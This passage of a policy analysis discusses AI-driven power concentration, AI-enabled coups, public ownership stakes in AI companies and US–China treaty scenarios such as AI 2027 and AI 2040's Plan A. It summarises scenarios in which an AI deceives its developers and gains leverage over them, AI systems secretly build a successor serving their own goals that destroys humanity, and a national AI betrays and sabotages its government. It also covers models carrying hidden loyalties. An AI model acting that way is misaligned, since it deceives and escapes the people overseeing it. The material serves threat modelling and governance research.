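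AI could replace people in all these roles without anyone planning to take power. A company would let AI make investment decisions because its competitors did, and a legislature would let AI draft laws because they had become too complex for its staff. Each decision could make sense on its own. Companies could then use their larger profits to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make replacing more people with AI easier. People might still vote, but the politicians they elected would rely on AI to explain the law and advise them on how to change it.

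Redistribution would not restore the public's bargaining power and could weaken it further. People who live on government payments no longer have any economic leverage over the government, which can use the payments as leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, which it says share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A slow process gives voters time to notice and object. But they would have to act while the changes still seemed useful, and a country that restricted AI on its own could lose ground to others.

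### Force without human cooperation

A small group could seize power much faster than that. Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person.

This might happen openly. During a crisis with a rival country, an army could rush to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. It could also happen in secret. The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors and eventually to systems the army bought. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons or hack the army's robots.

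People plotting a coup would not have to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Strikes after the coup would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could keep making fresh copies of one loyal model, so its supporters would never change their minds.

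All this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the open and secret forms also require armies or governments to rely on it. Forethought believes that safeguards could reduce the risk to very low levels. But a coup could come while the government still depended on its citizens for most of its revenue, so economic leverage alone would not prevent it.

### Norway, votes and property

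Norway shows that a government can become rich from a natural resource and still serve its people. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. It cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy did not.

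That finding is reassuring for established democracies that lead in AI. But Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs its people to work and serve in the army, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its people for revenue, work or military service.

Some autocracies share their wealth too. Eibl and Hertog (2023), which *The Intelligence Curse* also cites, found that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. This contradicts *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, which claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. However, surveillance and autonomous drones could remove the threat of revolt that made these rulers generous.

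The best reason for optimism is that sharing could become very cheap for the owners of AI. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a 10% tax would raise as much as the country's entire output today and still leave those owners far richer than before. Voters who had lost their wages would have good reason to demand such a tax. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation through which AI agents could own assets, points out that governments could tax those assets and redistribute the money. Owners who cared only about wealth would do better to pay 10% than to risk everything in a coup, but this argument is weaker for people who want power for its own sake.

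Property also gives people some protection, but most people own little of what would become valuable. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes American figures for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public stocks.

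Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income eventually to go to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots. AI software needs machines to run on, and when two things are useful only together, the scarcer one earns more. Machines will be the scarcer of the two because, unlike software, they can't be copied almost instantly. If they are right, a tax on wages would raise less and less revenue, and only policies that share the ownership of machines or the income from them would keep inequality down.

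### Agreeing before anyone knows who would benefit

Like deals between countries, limits on seizing power are easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose one of 100 politicians, officers and executives will end up able to take over, and each is equally likely to be that person. Each then has a 1% chance of ruling and a 99% chance of being ruled, so each should support strict limits unless the gain from ruling would be more than 99 times the loss from being ruled. Someone whose chance of ruling later rises to 60% should oppose the limits if the gain is more than two-thirds of the loss.

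A president or the head of a leading AI company already has a much better chance of winning a struggle for power than a member of Congress does, and few companies build the most capable models. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections, since any of them could lose to another. This argument is more convincing now than it will be when one project is clearly ahead.

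The limits that Forethought proposes include:

- giving no single person command of enough military AI to stage a coup
- buying military AI from several independent suppliers
- training AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties
- having outside auditors check models for hidden aims

Companies can adopt such rules faster than legislatures can, but they can also drop them more quickly and easily. A determined leader might remove some of the protections anyway, though doing so would warn others before the leader had full control.

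The rules also have to settle conflicts between instructions in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks what an AI should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. It would be much easier to agree on an answer before a sitting president wants a specific one.

### Ways to secure a share of the gains

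Most of the political argument in 2026 has been about money. In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give Americans a direct share in the growth from AI, according to the American Action Forum. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June with the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Fortune (2026) reported that it would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Quartz adds that the government would get board seats and votes.

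In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had offered the government about 5% of OpenAI and wanted other developers to do the same. Tom's Hardware reported that no other developer had indicated it would take part. Trump has also discussed "partnerships" in which the government would share AI companies' profits. Politicians and companies therefore agree more on the idea of a public stake than on its size or who would control it.

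The main schemes differ in how easily someone could cancel them:

| Scheme | What the public gets | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall pledge | A share of a company's profits above a very high level | The company, unless a court can enforce the pledge |
| Dividend paid from taxes | A regular payment | The legislature, by passing an ordinary law |
| Public fund that owns shares | Dividends, and sometimes votes | The government, by selling the shares or spending the income on something else |
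| Shares in citizens' own names | Dividends, votes and something to sell | A government willing to confiscate property; citizens can also sell too early |
| Allocation of computing power | Free use of AI | Whoever runs the data centres |
| Data centres under many independent owners | The ability to refuse to cooperate | Nobody alone, except by force or by buying out the owners |

OpenAI's history shows how weak a windfall pledge can be. The company originally limited its investors' profits and promised to distribute anything above the limit to the world. *The Intelligence Curse* points out that OpenAI moved to remove these limits long before its profits came near them.

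According to Morin (2026), Altman's proposed fund would be modeled on Alaska's, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since 1982. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion in grants to the company into a 10% stake. According to *Wind of change*, the stake came with no board seats or voting rights. Its value later rose almost sixfold, but citizens got neither a payment nor a say. Stanford makes a similar objection to the new proposals in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, since all of them would leave the shares with the government.

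Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", which would give every citizen an allocation of AI use. This would protect people from high prices, but they would still depend on someone else's machines. Spreading control of the machines would give the public more leverage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government or company could cut everyone else off. But having more owners would make a slowdown harder to verify and dangerous models harder to contain.

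### A yearly payment and a voting stake

Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Split among about 340 million people, the fund would be worth roughly $20,600 each, so the payment would require a yearly return of 4.9%. At the same return, a 5% stake in the same companies would pay each person about $100 a year, and a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion in July in OpenAI alone would pay about $6.

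Suppose a government can provide the $1,000 in three ways. It can pay it from taxes, with a 10% chance each year that a new law ends the programme. It can give people shares without votes, with a 2% chance each year that a government confiscates them and an 8% chance that the company stops paying dividends for good. Or it can give people shares with enough votes to make the company keep paying, which leaves only the risk of confiscation. Over 20 years, each person can expect:

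| Arrangement | Chance that payments end each year | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that the government can repeal | 10% | $8,800 |
| Shares without votes | About 10% | $8,900 |
| Shares with votes | 2% | $16,600 |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that ownership alone may add little. A company could reinvest its profits in more data centres, which would make its shares more valuable but would not help people who could not sell them.

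It also matters who casts the votes. If the government holds the shares and decides by ordinary law what to do with the dividends, the risk goes back to 10%. Worse, a president who controlled half the votes in every leading AI company would be much better placed to stage the kind of coup Forethought describes. It would be safer to give the votes to citizens or to independent trustees whom no president could dismiss. Citizens would also need protection against selling too cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers in the 1990s.

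The public has to secure any such stake early. *Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The case for acting early is even stronger for shares, because a company has more reason to give up part of its ownership while it still needs permits, workers and public support.

### Publics outside the leading countries

The American proposals would pay only Americans, although AI companies sell their products and replace workers worldwide. Sharing the same $340 billion a year among the world's 8.2 billion people would give each person about $41 a year. That would matter to the very poor, but American politicians don't need their votes to win elections.

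Growiec and colleagues point out that a country that relies on foreign-owned AI is in much the same position as one whose AI belongs to nobody, since the income goes elsewhere either way. Many poorer countries have tried to develop by offering cheap labour. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning from Korinek and Stiglitz that AI could end that strategy and increase inequality between countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a possible "algorithmic colonialism", in which a few countries control both power and knowledge unless AI ownership changes.

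These countries can still tax the AI that people use on their territory. If a country spends $10 billion a year on foreign AI services, a 20% tax raises up to $2 billion. But if the supplier has no real competitors, it may raise its prices, and the country's citizens would then pay most of the tax. It could also leave a small market. Countries would have more bargaining power if they set the same tax together.

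People outside the United States and China are not represented in the two governments' AI dialogue and can influence it only through their own governments. Forethought suggests giving foreign governments access to AI that is good at strategy, and formal rights over some decisions. Its precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave up that veto in January 1948, when it depended heavily on American aid.

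## Written scenarios and simulated negotiations

A written scenario has to describe who makes the offer, what each side hands over and what happens the following year, whereas a formal model can reduce a deal to a single number. Writing a scenario can therefore expose steps that don't fit together. For instance, a plan might need inspectors to find hidden chips two years before anyone has built their instruments. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions about one such scenario, argues that a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it in this way.

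Scenarios are much worse at showing how likely a plan is to succeed. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of happening. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that whatever happens will also include many unlikely events. A low probability is therefore not enough reason to reject a plan. It matters more whether the plan can still work when one or two of its steps go wrong.

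### The two treaties in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The United States starts with most of the world's computing power and China has about an eighth, but China narrows OpenBrain's lead by stealing one of its models. The United States responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. China can also threaten Taiwan, which makes most of the chips OpenBrain uses, and American officials draw up plans to strike Chinese data centres.

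These threats do not lead to a treaty while people still do the negotiating. By late 2027 an AI system called Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research, and staff find evidence that it is deceiving them. OpenBrain would lose much of its lead if it gave up Agent-4, which gives the system a kind of leverage over the company. The story then splits, depending on whether the company keeps using Agent-4.

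If they do, the American and Chinese governments build up their armies until both want to end the arms race. They accept a treaty under which their AI systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the peace. The two systems secretly build it to pursue a mixture of their own goals, and it later wipes out humanity.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a system it can control. China's AI does not share its government's aims and offers to betray that government in return for resources in space. The Americans accept. The two countries also sign an official peace treaty, but a few years later the Communist Party finds its AI sabotaging attempts to put down protests.

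Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, summarise the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The treaties fail because governments rely on negotiators whose aims they cannot check. Ordinary cheating by governments causes neither outcome, and better inspection of data centres would not have helped. China's leaders would have needed a way to test their own AI without relying on advice from that AI or its American counterpart.

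### How *Plan A* reaches an agreement

*AI 2040*, the next major scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, moves the deal to a time when people can still understand what they are signing. Published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

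Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains the rule behind the story: America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they plausibly would, including by trying to cheat. He contributed some of the writing but is not a listed author. The main events, as he, Mowshowitz, and Rodriguez and Cox describe them, are:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
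| 2029 | The United States proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts |
| Early 2030s | Both countries train stronger models in monitored data centres and raise a shared limit on capabilities together |
| 2033 | The United States begins paying each citizen $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AI that outperforms the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs |
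| 2040 | Governments give trusted AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

Several frightening advances, similar to the release of Claude Mythos, convince the American government that it has lost control of events. It still won't slow down alone, because its analysts expect China to use the time to overtake the United States. China has the same fears about AI, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position.

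The agreement begins with a temporary halt to training while both countries declare their chips and negotiate the details. After the halt, companies must publish their research methods and give outsiders access to their models, a rule called Total Research Transparency. Users' conversations stay private, and companies keep their model weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. Each country regulates its own companies, and if one dislikes something in the other's research, the two discuss whether to ban it.

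This openness lets other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo said in the interview that he wants to avoid a world in which a few chief executives or one president control all the most capable AI. Countries other than the two leaders receive data centres, access to models and a share of the wealth. But Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in making the rules.

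The plan also limits economic growth, because AI-driven growth could otherwise restart the contest. In Alexander's example, if the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be nine times the size of the Chinese one after a decade. Countries therefore agree to limit their growth to 100% a year, and they enforce the cap through tradable limits on computing power.

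#### The citizen's dividend

Most Americans lose their jobs in the scenario, so the government supports them with a dividend tied to the production of computing power. According to Alexander, the yearly payment rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The payment grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles at most once a year can grow only fourfold. The rest of the increase would have to come from a larger public share of output or from the way the scenario adjusts for prices, so it is better not to read these figures as ordinary incomes.

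The dividend also depends on voters or politicians insisting on it after most people have stopped working. Alexander expects trustworthy AI advisers to convince the public and its leaders of which policies will work. Good advice could help people see their interests, but it would not replace the leverage they had when the economy needed their labour.

### Would a shared fear be enough?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear of uncontrolled AI is not enough to produce a bargain that the United States and China would both keep. Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to reach the frontier, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better verification cannot solve this problem because it does not change who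 gains from the deal.

The larger the United States' lead, the more dangerous it would have to think a race is before it preferred a deal. Suppose a race ends in catastrophe for both countries with probability *s*, and otherwise the United States wins everything 80% of the time and China 20%. Racing is then worth 0.8(1 − *s*) to the United States and 0.2(1 − *s*) to China. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, so an equal split is worth 0.425 to each side. China does better by signing whatever the value of *s*, while the United States does better only if *s* is above about 47%.

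Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn against people. At those odds, both countries should sign. But a president who puts the risk at 10% would value racing at 0.72 and refuse to sign.

If the United States received 70% of the gains, its threshold would fall to 26%, and China would still do better than by racing. Research transparency makes such a division harder to maintain because it helps China catch up, but the United States could keep a larger share of the chips instead. Risk aversion would also make a deal easier, as would the size of the gains. Alexander thinks the gains are large enough to satisfy everyone, though that matters less to a government that mainly wants to stay ahead.

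*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* infers from the scenario that a treaty would be harder to reach if America lost its lead. In a discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of the plan, Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said that the United States would then have more. The example supports him, because if each country had an even chance of winning, both would do better with an equal split whenever *s* was above 15%. A smaller American lead could therefore make this particular deal easier to reach, unless each side was privately confident of winning.

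China has concerns besides money and safety. Friedman argues that its leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer a less capable AI industry under their own control to an international system that exposed sensitive research and restricted the army. The scenario predicts that the Party will change its mind once it sees what is at stake, but he thinks the obstacle is a difference of interests rather than a lack of information.

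### Can the American government deliver?

Even an alarmed president could not carry out the plan alone. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. The scenario leaves out much of this domestic bargaining by assuming that America chooses wisely.

The scenario predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, because they would lose power that they would otherwise gain. A comment on AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that a government worried enough to negotiate with China might simply take over the companies. A takeover would be easier to explain in an election campaign, but it could put the most capable AI under one president's control, which Plan A is meant to avoid.

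Friedman reports that Plan A's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, while Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". The wider definition may explain the higher figures.

Kokotajlo now suggests an easier first step, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to match it. He argues that this would slow both countries, because much of China's progress builds on American work. It would also let Chinese officials observe American regulation before they had to trust a promise. But China could decline the invitation and take advantage of the pause.

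### Signing to slow a rival

The scenario gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of victory and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader who quotes this passage on AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could still benefit from signing the agreement while running a secret project, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the project failed.

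This explains why China might sign, but not why it would cheat. Suppose that complying with the deal is worth 0.5 to China and racing without a deal is worth 0.2. A secret project has a 10% chance of winning the whole stake, worth 1. If it fails, the deal ends and China gets 0.2. Signing and cheating is then worth 0.28, which is better than having no deal but much worse than complying.

The result changes if the United States responds weakly. If China could expect 0.45 after its project was caught, cheating would be worth 0.505, slightly more than complying. A low chance of success is therefore not enough to deter a secret project. The other side also has to ensure that getting caught leaves the cheater much worse off, without reacting so harshly to every suspicion that it destroys the agreement.

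Another reader suggests a more modest view of the bargain, in which the United States would give up part of its lead in exchange for several years of safety research, expecting China to cheat a little and eventually leave. The deal could be worthwhile even if it did not last, as long as the cheating stayed small and researchers used the time well.

#### How much could China hide?

Alexander reports that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the deal without leaving the United States clear evidence. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors later find some of them.

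That is fifteen times as many chips as the largest secret project considered earlier. At the same chip speeds, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days. Alexander says a project with 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. This can be true only if the project would need far more than 10²⁷ FLOP, or if the limits on research kept it from finding better methods.

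The plan aims to keep the hidden share small by greatly expanding monitored computing power while restricting progress in algorithms. This is because secret projects can obtain better algorithms, while the new chips stay under inspection. Publishing research works against part of this strategy, because hidden projects can read it too. One participant in a discussion of the scenario on the forum GreaterWrong argued that researchers with unrestricted communication would probably discover an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted legal limits on sharing such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that these limits might help but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

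Neither openness nor secrecy would be enough after such a discovery. In the same discussion, another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could still run it without the other knowing.

Model weights are a more immediate danger. During the pause in the mid-2030s, monitored data centres would contain AI better than the best human experts. At the scenario's projected pace without a deal, going from such systems to superintelligence would take only two months. A secret project that stole the weights of one could skip most of the work of building superintelligence, which is one reason the plan recommends against releasing them publicly.

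### Data centres as hostages

The build-up of computing power creates another problem, which the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries could resume the race with far more chips. Kokotajlo estimates they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, and the race would be correspondingly faster.

Plan A deals with this by putting the new data centres where their owners cannot defend them. China builds its new ones in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips before they arrive. The United States likewise destroys its chips in Mongolia. Plan A calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It is meant to return both sides roughly to where they were before the deal.

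Two countries with equally vulnerable data centres could still suffer unequal losses. Suppose both economies have an output of 100, and the new data centres support 60 of it in the United States but only 30 in China. Destroying them would leave the United States with 40 and China with 70. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* warns that China might then trigger the destruction to gain an advantage unrelated to AI safety. The two governments would therefore have to keep similar numbers of chips in the hostage data centres and ensure that their economies depend on them to a similar degree.

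The same participant points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous advance in AI had happened. Friedman adds that, unlike nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, the data centres would be valuable targets that each side might feel it had to use or lose. Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who doubts that Canadian voters would accept Chinese data centres whose main attraction was that American forces could easily seize them. Mowshowitz does not think it would be especially hard to win their support if Canada gained enough money.

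#### Settling disputes

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that the plan contains only half an agreement, because it explains how each country would watch and threaten the other but not how they would decide what to ban. The two sides would disagree about which research was safe long before anyone destroyed a data centre. In one dispute in the scenario, the outcome depends on whether most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider a training method unsafe. A government would want firmer rules before exposing its economy to a rival.

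Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, and that he would welcome a better proposal. He still thinks that openness plus case-by-case bargaining would be a large improvement on the present. He compares this approach to the constant contact between American and Soviet staff during the Second World War, when the two countries worked together without fully trusting each other.

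The critique's preferred comparison, the World Trade Organization, has written procedures for settling disputes, but its appeals body became unable to hear new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. Firmer rules for Plan A would prevent some quarrels over what the parties had agreed, but either leading country could still stop following them.

Such rules would also have to protect people outside the two governments. Another participant in the discussion argued that the governments carrying out the plan could quietly drop its privacy protections and keep the power for themselves. Kokotajlo accepts that AI tends to concentrate power but thinks a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be much less dangerous than a single global dictator.

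### How long would it last?

According to Friedman, the paper's analysis gives its agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, and an agreement signed in 2029 would have a 49% chance of still working properly in 2040.

This is also the main reason they prefer a slowdown to a long halt, which they call Plan S. They would rather resume development under good conditions than have a halt break down and lead to a race. At the same yearly risk, an agreement would have only a 14% chance of lasting 30 years. Alexander cites the American–Russian START treaties, which lasted for decades but then broke down, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years.

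The argument depends on how much the alternatives differ in stability and danger. Raising the limit on AI every year gives governments more benefits to protect but also more to fight over. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks researchers who rely on AI to solve the safety problem are likely to reach wrong answers. He thinks Plan A is most likely to succeed by producing evidence that persuades governments to stop altogether. The scenario does allow the pause at expert-level AI to continue for as long as the safety problem remains unsolved.

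Its remaining options are for the United States to sabotage its rivals (Plan B), spend its existing lead on safety (Plan C) or race (Plan D). *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that the authors ask critics to compare the plan with real alternatives instead of a pleasant fantasy. That is a fair request, but Plan A could be the best option available and still fail to attract two governments. Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as notifications, limited inspections of civilian data centres and concessions that either side could withdraw.

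Smaller steps in the timetable would also give verification more time to mature. Alexander expects the necessary technology to take one or two years. Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists much of the core work as not started or not on track, although the scenario requires verification to cover nearly all of the world's AI chips in about three years.

### When people play the parts

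A scenario's writers can always make a rival accept a reasonable offer, but in a game someone else plays the rival. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, held over four years, in which participants act as governments and technology companies developing increasingly capable AI. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them. Races made the simulated world less stable, companies and their home governments wanted different things, and unexpected crises could quickly change the course of AI development.

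In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, by contrast, AI players never chose a concession. Those players faced an immediate confrontation, while the players in *Intelligence Rising* had time to make plans, so the difference does not show that people are better negotiators. The findings from the 43 games come from facilitators' observations, with no controlled comparison between different rules. The games are useful for finding ways a treaty can go wrong, but the share that ended well would not be an estimate of the real chance of success.

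The games and *Plan A* both suggest that a deal could break down after the parties sign it, if a crisis or a change in relative power gives one of them a reason to leave. *AI 2027* adds the danger that both governments could keep their promises while their AI systems betray them. A government would have to test for this before letting such systems negotiate, because it might be unable to undo the result.

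Cybersecurity matters in all three. It was a recurring theme in the games, theft lets China narrow the gap in *AI 2027*, and a stolen expert-level model could ruin the decade of delay in *Plan A*. Protecting model weights is therefore one of the few preparations for a treaty that a company or government can begin alone. It would make it harder for one country to steal the finished system, without preventing countries from sharing research methods later.
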